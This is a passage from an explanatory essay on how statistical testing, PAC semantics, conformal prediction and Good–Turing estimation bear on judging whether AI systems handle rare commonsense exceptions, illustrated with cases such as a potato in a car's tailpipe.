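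Learned rules can also build on one another. Juba (2016), in *Integrated Common Sense Learning and Planning in POMDPs*, mentions an early demonstration by Loizos Michael and Valiant. Their program used a corpus of half a million sentences and had to restore a word missing from a sentence, for 268 different target words. The baseline used learned rules about the nearby words and their parts of speech, an approach that had already worked well on many language tasks. Michael and Valiant then had the program learn additional commonsense rules and chain them, so that the conclusion of one rule could trigger another, and its predictions measurably improved. The experiment is mainly of historical interest now that language models train on a similar task with vastly more text, but it showed that chaining uncertain rules can improve accuracy more than accumulated errors reduce it, at least on average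 over ordinary sentences.

### Plans that usually work

Brendan Juba explicitly applied PAC semantics to the qualification problem. His 2012 paper considers programs that plan by reasoning from explicit rules, including rules that nothing changes unless some action changes it. These rules deal with the frame problem but run into the qualification problem, because it is "essentially impossible" to state every way something could change or fail to change. At best, Juba writes, such rules fully describe a toy world, but planners that use them still produce reasonable plans.

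Juba explains that the rules are approximations. A plan that relies on them may fail for unanticipated reasons but is still useful in ordinary circumstances. He suggests that if each state of the world leads to the next with certain probabilities, one can reasonably expect the rules to be (1 − ε)-valid for some small ε > 0, and that they are true in this sense. Juba notes that the earliest researchers on probabilistic planning already held this view. His contribution is a single standard of truth for rules that people write and rules that a program learns, so that one argument can use both.

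His example is an aviary in which all birds fly except penguins, and all penguins eat fish. A visitor who sees at feeding time that most of the birds don't eat fish can infer that most of them fly, without having seen them fly. If 90 percent of the birds don't eat fish, then "this bird flies" is at least 0.9-valid for a bird picked at random. The inference uses ordinary logic, and the error in the conclusion is at most the sum of the errors in the premises.

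Juba's 2016 paper uses the example of a robot that carries balls between two rooms. Under the textbook rules, a robot that picks up a ball always ends up holding it, but Juba's robot fails to pick up a ball 1 percent of the time. When it carries a ball to the other room, it has a 1 percent chance of dropping the ball in the room it is leaving and a 1 percent chance of dropping it on arrival. The rule that the pick-up works is therefore 0.99-valid, and the rule that the robot keeps hold of a ball until it puts the ball down is 0.98-valid. Neither rule includes the causes of failure, because the 1 or 2 percent covers all of them, as Tenenberg and Weber's frequencies do.

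Juba could choose the failure rates in this example because he invented the robot. For a real robot, someone would have to measure them, and the measurements would cover only what the robot had tried. Juba makes this limit explicit. He calls whatever way of choosing actions produced the agent's records the reference policy. He promises good plans only among action sequences that this policy takes with at least some minimum probability µ, and he calls these sequences µ-typical. If µ is 1 percent, there can be at most 100 such sequences, and 1,000 records should contain roughly 10 or more examples of each. A robot that chooses at random among five actions will take any particular three-step sequence about once in 125 attempts, but any particular ten-step sequence only about once in 10 million.

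Juba considers this restriction reasonable for everyday cases, in which someone has taught the agent what to do or the plan is very simple. He also argues that some such restriction seems necessary, because an environment can work like a combination lock, where the only way to find the right sequence is to try many wrong ones. But the restriction leaves out much of what an agent would need to learn about exceptions. Drivers almost never pull potatoes out of tailpipes, so a record of what drivers normally do contains almost no information about whether the car will start afterwards.

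### Infinitely many objects, and exceptions out of sight

Juba's early work dealt with a fixed, finite list of yes-or-no facts. Commonsense rules are about cars in general, including cars that nobody has built yet. Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, extended PAC semantics to a logic with infinitely many objects. They relied on the fact that, for their kind of rule, all the objects that neither the background knowledge nor the question names are interchangeable. A program can therefore check the named objects and a few others instead of all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of how often a conclusion holds will not be too high by more than γ if it has

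m ≥ (1/2γ²) ln(2/δ)

random examples. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 738 examples, however many objects there are.

The result covers questions about particular objects, such as whether this car will start. It doesn't cover whether every car will start, because no finite set of observations can show that something is true of infinitely many objects. Belle and Juba acknowledged this and suggested that a program might instead accept any general rule that its examples do not contradict, provided that examples would often contradict the rule if it were false.

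Ge and Juba developed this suggestion. They assume that when a rule is false in some situation, an observer of that situation will see a counterexample with probability at least η. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of 1/η. If only one violation in ten is visible, 3,000 examples with no visible violation support a bound of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, just as they would if a grader overlooked nine errors in ten. Ge and Juba prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If violations are never visible, no amount of data helps, because a world in which the rule always holds and a world in which it often fails can produce the same observations.

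Their assumption matters when test items are short written descriptions. Suppose a tester takes the items from drivers' reports and works out the right answers from the reports alone. If a car failed to start because of an obstacle that no driver noticed, the report won't mention the obstacle, and the answer key may say that the car should have started. A model that makes the same mistake will be marked correct. Random sampling covers exceptions that nobody has listed, but only if their effects show up in the grading.

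### The best available standard

Valiant (2008) argues in *Knowledge Infusion* that a system with common sense should above all be robust. Each piece of its knowledge is uncertain, and the interactions between pieces are even more so, but the uncertainty in its conclusions should at least be under control.

The simplest evidence of such control is a test like the 3,000-item one, where it doesn't matter how the system works or who built it.

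Sometimes the only evidence is that the system fits a set of cases that its builders already had. A good fit is weaker evidence than a fresh test, because the builders may have tried many systems before finding one that fits. If they chose from N possible systems, and the chosen one makes no errors on n random cases, a standard bound on its average error at confidence 1 − δ is

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

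With N = 20 and 95 percent confidence, this gives the same doubled bound as for the developer with 20 versions. If the builders made 1,000 independent yes-or-no choices to fit the data, ln N is 693, and 3,000 cases without an error support a bound of only 23 percent. They would need nearly 700,000 error-free cases to lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

A designer might also prove, before seeing any data, that a learning method will produce an accurate system. Valiant's own proposal, knowledge infusion, offers a guarantee that depends on the learning method. Machines acquire common sense by learning rules and then reasoning with them, and he describes their errors as bounded in terms of the inverse of the learning effort, so more effort gives a tighter bound. Such a proof has to assume that some rule simple enough for the method to learn fits the world well.

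In his 1998 paper, Valiant saw little hope that any system would ever describe the world in detail, and he limited the claims of PAC semantics to what a system can check by observation. These remarks suggest an argument that statistical correctness is the best available for knowledge that nobody has turned into axioms:

1. Nobody has a set of axioms from which the right commonsense conclusions follow.
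2. Without such axioms, nobody can prove that a system's conclusions are right in every situation.
3. People can still compare the system's conclusions with what actually happens, one case at a time.
4. Such comparisons can show how often the system is right on the distribution that the cases came from, but nothing stronger.
5. So being right with high probability on a distribution is the best kind of correctness available for common sense.

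The first premise is hard to dispute after decades of work on sentences like "birds normally fly". The fourth is more doubtful, because someone who knows why a rule holds can sometimes make a stronger claim than a count of successes would support. A mechanic knows that an engine can't run if its exhaust gas has nowhere to go, and this covers potatoes, packed snow and any other blockage, including kinds that no test has contained. Valiant could reply that people learned about engines from experience too, so the mechanic's knowledge is also only probably and approximately correct. That seems right, but the mechanic's knowledge comes from far more evidence than 3,000 questions about cars, and a tester who ignores it is discarding that evidence.

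Even if all five steps of the sampling argument are right, they don't show that the best available standard is good enough, which the argument also requires. As with aircraft software, the best statistical evidence anyone can collect may still fall short of what safety requires. For a model that advises people about starting their cars, being right 99.9 percent of the time may well be enough, because a wrong answer usually wastes a few minutes. The argument is a good reason not to demand certainty about common sense, but the tolerable ε depends on how much harm the errors would do.

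### How much of the qualification problem this answers

PAC semantics most directly helps a tester judge whether a system handles exceptions, because it provides a precise claim and a way to check it. It also partly answers McCarthy's question of how to state a rule without listing its exceptions. An incomplete rule can be true in a definite sense, and a system can add qualifications as it learns them. McCarthy would probably not have accepted this as a full answer, since he denied that situations like the one at the river have probabilities.

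Truth on a distribution is less useful for acting and recovering from failure. The plans in Juba's 2016 paper can branch on what the robot observes, so a plan can include a second attempt when the first pick-up fails. If the two attempts fail independently, the robot fails only once in 10,000 times. But this works only for failures that the plan provides for. If someone had glued the ball to the floor, the robot would need to work out why its attempts keep failing, and a high rate of past success would not help it do that.

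The approach's own proponents acknowledge that it has limits even as an answer to the tester's question. Valiant insisted in 1998 that anyone making such a claim must specify both the task and the distribution of inputs. One of his examples is a program that comments on essays by twelve-year-olds, and he notes that drawing the essays from a different source would make it a different test. In 2026 he applied the same standard to large language models. Their developers train and test them on predicting text, so PAC learning justifies trusting their prose to be fluent, but he sees no comparable basis for trusting its content. Developers could assemble suitable training data for any specific task, but this seems to work only one task at a time, and there is no limit to the tasks people might want done. A model's perfect score on 3,000 questions about everyday actions is therefore evidence about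 how it handles those questions, not about how it would manage a household.

Reasoning in several steps weakens the guarantee. If a system chains two rules that are each 90 percent accurate, Valiant expects the conclusion to be at least about 80 percent accurate, provided the distribution stays reasonably stable.

The most important concession is in the 1998 paper, where Valiant promised that intelligent systems would have a learned response to defaults, contradictory data and similar difficulties, or at least "to all but the rarer manifestations of them". Someone who wants a system to work well on most days can accept that exclusion. But the rarer manifestations include the potato in the tailpipe, the hawk over the exhaust stack and nearly everything else McCarthy's critic would bring up.

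## High average accuracy with failure on every exception

A system can get every exception wrong and still score very well. Suppose one test item in 1,000 describes an exception, such as a car with a potato in its tailpipe. An always-default system ignores such details and answers "yes, it will work" to every item. Its accuracy is 99.9 percent, even though it misses every exception.

If exceptions make up 1 in 1,000 items, a system that fails on every exception can get a perfect score on a random 3,000-item test only if the test contains no exceptions. The chance of that is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent, so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that a system isn't like this one. That evidence weakens quickly as exceptions become rarer.

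| Exceptions | Accuracy of the always-default system | Average number of exceptions in 3,000 items | Chance of a clean pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 30 | less than one in a trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 0.03 | 97% |

When a sample contains no exceptions, a system that always gives the default answer matches a perfect system on every question, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

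### Testing on exceptions

Average error combines two error rates:

average error = P(exception) × error on exceptions + P(ordinary case) × error on ordinary cases.

The last term can't be negative, so

error on exceptions ≤ average error / P(exception).

If a model answers 3,000 sampled items without an error, its average error rate is at most 0.1 percent. If one case in 100 is an exception, the error rate on exceptions is therefore at most 10 percent. If one case in 1,000 is an exception, the bound is 100 percent, so the test doesn't rule out failure on every exception.

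The obvious remedy is to test the system on exceptions alone. The system that always gives the default answer would then fail on the first item. A system that errs on 10 percent of exceptions has a 4.7 percent chance of answering 29 randomly chosen ones correctly, so 29 correct answers out of 29 show with about 95 percent confidence that the error rate on exceptions is below 10 percent.

The 29 items are hard to find. If one case in 1,000 is an exception, a tester who draws from the sampling distribution needs 29,000 items on average to find 29 exceptions, and about 38,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding that many. Sorting the exceptions from the other items doesn't save much work, because recognizing an exception to a yes-or-no question means working out the right answer. A tester who knows how common exceptions are could skip the sorting. 30,000 items with no errors bound the average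 error rate at 0.01 percent, and dividing that by one in 1,000 again bounds the error rate on exceptions at 10 percent.

Oversampling takes far fewer items. The tester can write or collect 29 varied items about potatoes and get a 10 percent bound for potatoes. Doing the same for 100 kinds of exception takes 2,900 items, or about 7,300 if the tester wants 95 percent confidence that all 100 bounds hold at once, which is still only a quarter of 30,000. But the tester has to name the 100 kinds first, so oversampling can't cover an exception nobody has thought of, such as a hawk dropping something on an exhaust stack.

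### Why no test covers each case

A driver about to turn the key cares more about her own car than about the average car. Statisticians have studied this kind of concern in conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, on average over all cases.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. A 22-year-old patient would want a guarantee that holds for people like her, or ideally for her.

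In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved that a guarantee for every individual case is useless without assumptions about the distribution. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in a tiny region around one situation, which is described in such detail that the chance of meeting exactly that situation is zero. Within that region, the two worlds have opposite right answers. Data from the two worlds will almost always look the same, so a method that learns from the data will almost always give the same output in both. To guarantee that the output includes the right answer in either world, the method has to include both answers.

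For yes-or-no questions and a 95 percent guarantee, "yes" and "no" must each be in the set at least 95 percent of the time, so both are there at least 90 percent of the time. The driver would usually be told that her car will either start or not start. When the answer is a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, the range usually has to be infinitely long. Barber and colleagues describe an even less informative method that would still be right 95 percent of the time for every patient. Without using any information about the patient, it could give the range "any number at all" 95 percent of the time and no answer the other 5 percent.

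These results are about methods that learn from data, but someone testing a finished system has the same problem. If a system fails in only one situation, and that situation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the system passes a 3,000-item test 99.7 percent of the time. The driver therefore can't conclude from a pass that she isn't in that situation.

Vovk's result doesn't apply to situations with a positive probability, because a method can wait until it has seen many examples of exactly the same situation. If the tester samples from a stored pool of two million descriptions, every description has a positive probability. But to be sure that the system is right about each of them, the tester would have to check them all, which would take more than 33,000 hours at a minute each. The other ways to avoid Vovk's result require knowledge beyond the data. According to *Conformal Prediction*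 (2020), a review of the field, precise guarantees for individual cases are possible if someone knows the true distribution or is willing to assume one.

### Guarantees for groups

A weaker guarantee would cover only groups of at least a certain size. Barber and colleagues consider a 5 percent limit on errors in any group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A method can meet this limit by being wrong on at most 0.5 percent of all patients, since 5 percent of a tenth is 0.5 percent. The same calculation gave the 10 percent bound for exceptions from 30,000 clean items. They proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can do essentially better, so the ranges have to be about as wide as if the doctor had asked for 99.5 percent accuracy overall.

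The demand is so hard to meet when every possible group is allowed because one group consists of exactly the cases the system gets wrong. That group's error rate is 100 percent, so the system can meet the demand only if the group is smaller than the minimum size.

Better guarantees are possible if someone fixes the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. The groups can overlap, and there can be infinitely many, as long as the collection is simple compared with the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. The collection of all groups of the form "patients within some distance of this one" has a VC dimension only one higher than the number of measurements on each patient. A tester could use groups like "cars with something in the exhaust" in the same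 way, but would still need enough items from each group.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows what an average implies about individual cases. Its simplest bound follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average. If a system's average error is 0.1 percent, at most 1 percent of cases can have a 10 percent or higher chance of a wrong answer, and the system can be certain to fail on at most 0.1 percent. The bound doesn't restrict which cases these are. The always-default system fails on as many cases as the bound permits, and all of them are exceptions.

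Colombo gets a tighter bound by measuring how much the success rate varies from case to case. The paper's experiments estimate each case's success rate from the most similar cases, and the guarantee assumes that this estimate is never off by more than a known amount. That assumption is reasonable if similar cases behave similarly, but everyday exceptions often violate it. For example, a car with a potato in its tailpipe may not start, even though it looks almost exactly like the car next to it.

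The same limits apply to language models. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that save money by sending easy questions to a model that answers immediately and hard ones to a model that reasons at length. An earlier method guaranteed that this would reduce accuracy only slightly on average, but it allowed arbitrarily large losses on some kinds of question. A guarantee for every individual question is possible only if the system sends almost all questions to the slower model, which would save little money.

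Huang and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as each subject in a set of math problems. With a tolerance of 5 percent, this kept the loss in every group within the limit, while the earlier method did not. If no groups are supplied, their system groups questions by how uncertain the faster model is. That wouldn't help with an always-default system, which is equally sure of all its answers. They measure loss by comparing the combined system's answers with the slower model's, not with the truth, so if both models ignore potatoes, the measured loss is zero.

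### Small exceptions add up

It would also be a mistake to dismiss each exception because it is rare. Suppose 10,000 different obstacles can each stop a car, and each is present on one morning in 100,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is present is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

A driver who considered each obstacle separately could reasonably ignore them all, but would then be stranded almost one morning in ten.

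A random sample of 3,000 items will almost certainly catch the always-default system. Any particular obstacle has only a 3 percent chance of appearing, but the sample will contain nearly 300 cars that don't start. A system that knows about 9,900 of the obstacles and ignores the other 100 is much harder to catch. Its average error rate is about 0.09 percent, so it has about a 7 percent chance of passing without an error.

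The 9.5 percent figure depends on the obstacles being independent. The car would fail to start on one morning in 100,000 if they always occurred together, and on 10 percent of mornings if no two ever did. That 10 percent is the sum of the 10,000 probabilities, and the failure rate can never exceed it, a limit called the union bound.

The union bound is the reason that the errors of the premises added up in Juba's aviary example. His Proposition 2 gives the general form. If a conclusion follows logically from k rules, and rule i is (1 − εᵢ)-valid on the sampling distribution, the conclusion is at least

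(1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ))-valid.

A conclusion that depends on 100 rules, each 0.999-valid, could be false in almost 10 percent of cases.

Juba's Proposition 3 shows that no better general formula exists for someone who knows only how accurate each rule is. It assumes that no rule follows from the others and that the errors sum to less than 1. His proof constructs a distribution in which no two rules fail together. For each rule i, with error rate εᵢ, it assigns probability εᵢ to a situation in which that rule is false and all the others are true. The remaining probability goes to a situation in which all the rules are true. Each rule then has its given accuracy, but all of them hold together with probability only 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₖ).

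A tester can avoid adding up the errors by testing the rules together. If all 100 rules hold in each of the same 3,000 random situations, the bound for the whole set is 0.1 percent. The errors still have to be added when someone tests the rules separately and combines them later, as a system that chains rules may do in ways no tester tried.

### The lottery paradox

The extreme case is the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it seems rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win.

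In Juba's terms, each belief is 0.999-valid. The 1,000 error probabilities add up to 1, so Proposition 2 guarantees nothing about the combination. The lottery is the worst case under the union bound because two tickets never win at once, so the errors never overlap. Kyburg's solution was to accept each belief but not their combination.

Poole (1990), in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, showed that default rules lead to the same paradox without any numbers. Suppose a program knows only that Tweety is a bird, and has defaults about how birds move, how big they are and where they nest. It concludes that Tweety isn't an emu or a penguin, because those don't fly. It also rules out hummingbirds, because they are an unusual size, and sandpipers, because they nest on the ground. If every kind of bird except the canary is unusual in some way, the program concludes that Tweety is a canary. If canaries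 are unusual too, the program has ruled out every kind of bird, and it can no longer reliably conclude that Tweety flies.

Poole thought this would be normal in any large collection of knowledge, since people divide birds into kinds because each kind is exceptional in some way. Like Kyburg, he preferred to keep the individual conclusions without combining them. The philosopher John Pollock treated such cases differently in *Justification and Defeat* (1994), but Doerpmund argued in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (1997) that Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning fails for the same reason as the others.

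Reasoning with probabilities avoids the paradox, but the paradox returns if a tester turns a sampling guarantee into a plain belief that the system "gets these questions right". If the system's error rate is 0.1 percent, trusting its next answer is reasonable, but the chance that its next 3,000 answers are all correct is only about 5 percent.

### One exception and 999,999 false conclusions

A single exception can also do far more damage than its probability would lead a tester to expect. *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains* (Kuželka, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a million individuals, of which only the first has some rare property. A program uses the rule that if any individual has the property, so does any other. The rule's accuracy on random pairs of individuals is 0.999998, because it is false only for pairs that include the first individual, which are 999,999 out of about 500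 billion. A tester who checked 3,000 random pairs would see no violation 99.4 percent of the time. But if the program is told that the first individual has the property, it wrongly concludes that the other 999,999 do too.

Their second example uses a more plausible kind of rule. The individuals form a chain, and the rule passes the property from each one to the next. Only one pair in about 500 billion, the first two individuals, violates the rule. But if the program knows that the first has the property and knows all the links, it still draws 999,999 false conclusions, because each false conclusion becomes a premise for the next.

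In both examples, the rule looks accurate because it applies to hardly any random pair. But the program uses the rule in exactly the cases where it fails, so a low error rate on random pairs doesn't limit how many false statements the program will derive.

Kuželka and colleagues address this by restricting how the program reasons. The first restriction is that every conclusion must follow from facts about at most k individuals. With k = 2, the program makes at most one mistake in the chain, because it can't use one conclusion to reach the next. This doesn't help with the first example, where every false conclusion needs only two individuals. The second restriction is that many different groups of individuals must support a conclusion. In the first example, only one pair supports each false conclusion, so requiring even two would block all 999,999. These restrictions make it possible to bound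 the number of false conclusions, but the program also misses some true ones.

### Whether rare cases matter more

In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue that exceptions are a large part of the problem of commonsense reasoning. They describe a "long tail", in which a few kinds of case are very common and a vast number of others are each very rare. The phrase "gymnasts writing novels" is easy to understand, but they found no instance of it on Google. A robot waiter has to know not to pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but texts hardly ever mention this and the robot will hardly ever use the knowledge.

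They suspected that common sense has a long tail in both respects. If so, a system that learns from text has the fewest examples of the cases that a random test is least likely to include, so the test would tend to miss the system's weakest points.

The always-default system is an extreme example, though. Davis and Marcus point out that an intelligent robot could handle a cockroach in a glass by using more general knowledge, such as what people are willing to drink, without knowing about that case specifically. The same knowledge would cover wasps, cigarette ends and many other things that no test includes. Passing every ordinary case doesn't show whether a system has such knowledge. Davis and Marcus also accept that partial success is enough for some applications.

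Hector Levesque, a computer scientist who works on knowledge representation, similarly objects to what he calls an engineering strategy, in which builders handle the most common cases first and stop after covering, say, 99.9 percent. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), he and Ronald Brachman distinguish having common sense from knowing many commonsense facts, and note that people don't use common sense all the time. If people need common sense mainly when routine fails, a test made up mostly of routine cases measures something other than common sense.

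The natural reply is to count what errors cost instead of how many there are. If c(x) is the cost of a wrong answer in case x, then

expected loss = average of c(x) × (1 if the system errs on x, 0 if not), with x drawn from D.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 in an ordinary case and 500 in an exception, and one case in 1,000 is an exception. The always-default system has an expected loss of 0.5 per case. A system that gets every exception right but errs on 1 percent of ordinary cases has an expected loss of about 0.01. The second system makes ten times as many errors but does one-fiftieth of the harm. A tester can therefore correct the fifth premise of the sampling argument by requiring a small expected loss instead of a small average error. Vovk makes a similar allowance for spam filters, with separate error limits for letting spam through and for blocking a real email, because letting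 spam through usually does much less harm.

Levesque had already considered this reply. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an excerpt from his book of the same name, describes estimating the average of a trillion numbers by sampling. Most of the numbers are tiny, but about one in a thousand is around a million, and about one in a million is around 10 billion. After a billion draws, the sample average has long been steady at 10,000. The next draw is 100 trillion, which raises the average to 100,000, the true figure. Levesque then supposes that each number is the deaths in one year from a new technology meant to replace something that kills 36,000 people a year. The technology looks much safer than the status quo for a billion simulated years, until the next draw shows that it is much more dangerous.

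The example shows that expected loss is only as reliable as the limit on how bad an error can be. If no error has a loss greater than B, a system that makes no errors on n items has an expected loss of at most about B × 3/n. With B = 500 and 3,000 items, this bound is 0.5 per case, no better than the always-default system. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 150,000 items. When a system makes some errors, the guarantee of Huang and colleagues also needs a maximum loss, and the number of items needed for a given margin grows with the square of B.

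By the same calculation, if a billion draws include nothing above 10 billion, numbers above 10 billion could still have a probability of three in a billion. If they can be as large as 100 trillion, they could add 300,000 to the average, so a careful observer would not have announced an average of about 10,000. Without a limit on their size, no number of draws would bound the average. Deaths do have a limit, since a technology can't kill more people than there are, so a billion draws would be plenty to estimate average deaths.

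Expected loss is therefore a good answer when someone can say how much harm the worst error would do and can test enough items. It also helps with oversampling, because a tester who knows which exceptions are most harmful can test those most heavily. Wrong advice about starting a car usually does little harm, but a driver who follows it in a closed garage could die of carbon monoxide poisoning. A tester who has thought of closed garages can write 300 items about them, but if nobody has, they appear in the sample only as often as they naturally occur, however much harm an error there would do.

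## Estimating exceptions that no test has shown

If none of the 3,000 items mentions a closed garage, the test provides no evidence about closed garages in particular. But statisticians can use the sample to estimate the total probability of all the missing kinds of situation without naming any of them. This is the best statistical reply to the complaint that a random sample provides no information about what it leaves out.

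The method comes from wartime codebreaking. According to *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000), part of the key for the German navy's Enigma machine was a three-letter sequence that someone picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. People tended to open the book at the same places, such as a crease in the binding, so some sequences came up repeatedly. Alan Turing had a sample of sequences already used and wanted to know how likely the current one was to be among them. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953, with Turing's permission.

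### Kinds that appear once

The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of case that have not appeared in the sample. For a sample of n items, the Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds that appear exactly once) / n.

Suppose the 3,000 items are situations that users described last month, and the tester sorts them by what might stop the action from working. Flat batteries appear 200 times and empty tanks 150 times, but 120 kinds of problem appear only once, including a potato in a tailpipe. The estimate is 120/3,000, or 4 percent, so about one new situation in 25 will be of a kind not found among the 3,000 items.

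This works because we can set aside each item in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 2,999. It doesn't for the 120 items that are the only ones of their kind. Since 4 percent of the items would have been of a new kind to someone who had seen all the rest, about 4 percent of future items will probably be of a new kind too.

The algebra is short. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n independent draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

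expected estimate = sum over kinds of p(1 − p)^(n−1).

A kind with probability p is absent from n − 1 draws with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), and if absent it adds p to the missing mass. Summing p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all kinds therefore gives exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. Using this sum for n draws makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

The derivation requires independent draws. If the tester rewords each of thirty situations a hundred times, every kind appears a hundred times and none appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero however much the thirty situations leave out.

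### How far off the estimate can be

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular sample. McAllester and Schapire proved that, at confidence 1 − δ and for any distribution,

missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √( ln(3/δ) / n ).

With 3,000 items and 95 percent confidence, the added margin is about 17 percentage points, so the tester can conclude only that the missing mass is below 21 percent. Later results are tighter. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) puts the missing mass within about 9 points of the estimate, so at most about 13 percent here. Reducing that margin to one point would take roughly 260,000 items.

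These bounds have to hold for every distribution at high confidence, and the typical error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at about 0.61/n for a sample of n items. With 3,000 items, the typical error is at most about 1.4 percentage points.

An error of 1.4 percentage points matters little if the missing mass is 4 percent, but a lot if it is 0.01 percent. Suppose every item belongs to one of ten common kinds, except that one case in 10,000 has a potato in the tailpipe. A sample of 3,000 items has a 74 percent chance of including no potato. Each common kind will then appear many times, so the estimate of the missing mass will be zero. That is only 0.01 percentage points too low, but it leaves out the only exception.

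Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no better formula can fix this in general. Their proof uses distributions in which each outcome is about half as likely as the one before, and some of the rare outcomes split into two parts, with a quarter and three quarters of the probability. Two such distributions can differ only in which part is the larger. They sometimes produce identical samples, and their missing masses are then in the ratio 7 to 5. Any estimator must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong by a substantial proportion for at least one. Larger samples don't remove the problem, because it recurs among rarer outcomes.

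The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate relative to the true value when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that a great many rare kinds share a substantial part of the probability. If everyday situations have the long tail that Davis and Marcus suspected, they are a favorable case for the method. Seeing 120 kinds once each gives a tester some evidence of such a tail, but a tester who sees no kind exactly once has much less reason to trust the resulting estimate of zero.

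### What a clean pass adds

Software testers have used the same estimate to decide when to stop looking for bugs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose automated testing tool helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much testing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience. Böhme proposed borrowing methods from ecologists, who face a similar problem when they count species. In one study, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from less than half a hectare of rain forest. They found 6,144 species and still had to estimate how many they had missed.

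In Böhme's version, test inputs are the animals and program behaviors are the species. An input that triggers an error counts as its own species. If no error has appeared, any errors belong to undiscovered species, so their total probability can't exceed the missing mass. *STADS* (2018) uses this to estimate the risk that remains after a test run that finds no errors.

For the 3,000 graded items, that limit is about 4 percent, which is much weaker than the 0.1 percent that the tester already has from the rule of three. Dividing the 0.1 percent by the 4 percent, as with exceptions, is more informative, because it limits the error rate on unseen kinds to

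0.1% / 4% = 2.5%.

A test of 120 items without an error would give the same bound, because the system correctly answered 120 items that were each the only one of their kind. An error-free result on a varied sample is therefore evidence that the system can handle kinds of situation the test did not include. But if the missing mass is really 1 percent, the bound weakens to 10 percent.

The 2.5 percent is an average over the unseen kinds, weighted by how common they are. If there are 120 unseen kinds, each with a probability of one in 3,000, the system could be wrong every time about three of them, and the calculation would not show which three.

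Böhme also gives formulas that use the number of kinds that appear exactly twice to estimate how many kinds remain unseen and how much further testing would reduce the missing mass. If 60 kinds appear twice, the estimated number of unseen kinds is 120²/(2 × 60), or 120, and another 3,000 items should reduce the missing mass from 4 percent to about 1.5 percent. This forecast is less reliable than the estimate of the missing mass, because the same 4 percent could be spread over far more kinds, each much rarer, in which case another 3,000 items would reduce it by less.

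### Who decides what a kind is

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the tester sorts the items. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, points out that someone has chosen a unit and a coding convention before any formula applies. If the tester treats every distinct description as its own kind, nearly all 3,000 appear once and the estimated missing mass is close to 100 percent. If the only kinds are "something is wrong" and "nothing is wrong", both appear many times and the estimate is zero. Neither figure is a mistake, because they estimate different quantities.

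A useful way to sort situations is to group those that can be judged with the same knowledge. A potato and packed snow in a tailpipe could both count as a blocked exhaust. But a car with a potato in one of its two tailpipes would also fall under "blocked exhaust" unless the tester thought to make it a separate kind. The tester doesn't need to list the exceptions in advance, but does need to recognize which differences matter.

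In the 1990s, the software engineer John Rushby objected to any such reasoning from tested cases to untested ones. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because it responds smoothly to load, but a program can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replies that the statistical estimates don't assume smoothness, and that typical programs don't resemble the contrived ones in which a branch almost never runs. Estimates of the total probability of unseen behavior indeed don't assume smoothness, but the observation about typical programs gives a tester no guarantee about a particular one.

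Böhme also notes that the guarantee covers only errors that the testing tool can both produce and recognize. If an Android app fails only when the battery is low, a tool that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, and the estimate won't include it. Similarly, the missing mass of a sample of users' descriptions doesn't include situations that users never describe to the model.

### New kinds that a system can handle

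A system may handle a kind of situation correctly even if no test has included it. Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts helps explain why, although they apply it to the data a language model learns from and not to a test. An example of an arbitrary fact is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday and why. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, is one a model can work out from general rules even if nobody has ever written it down.

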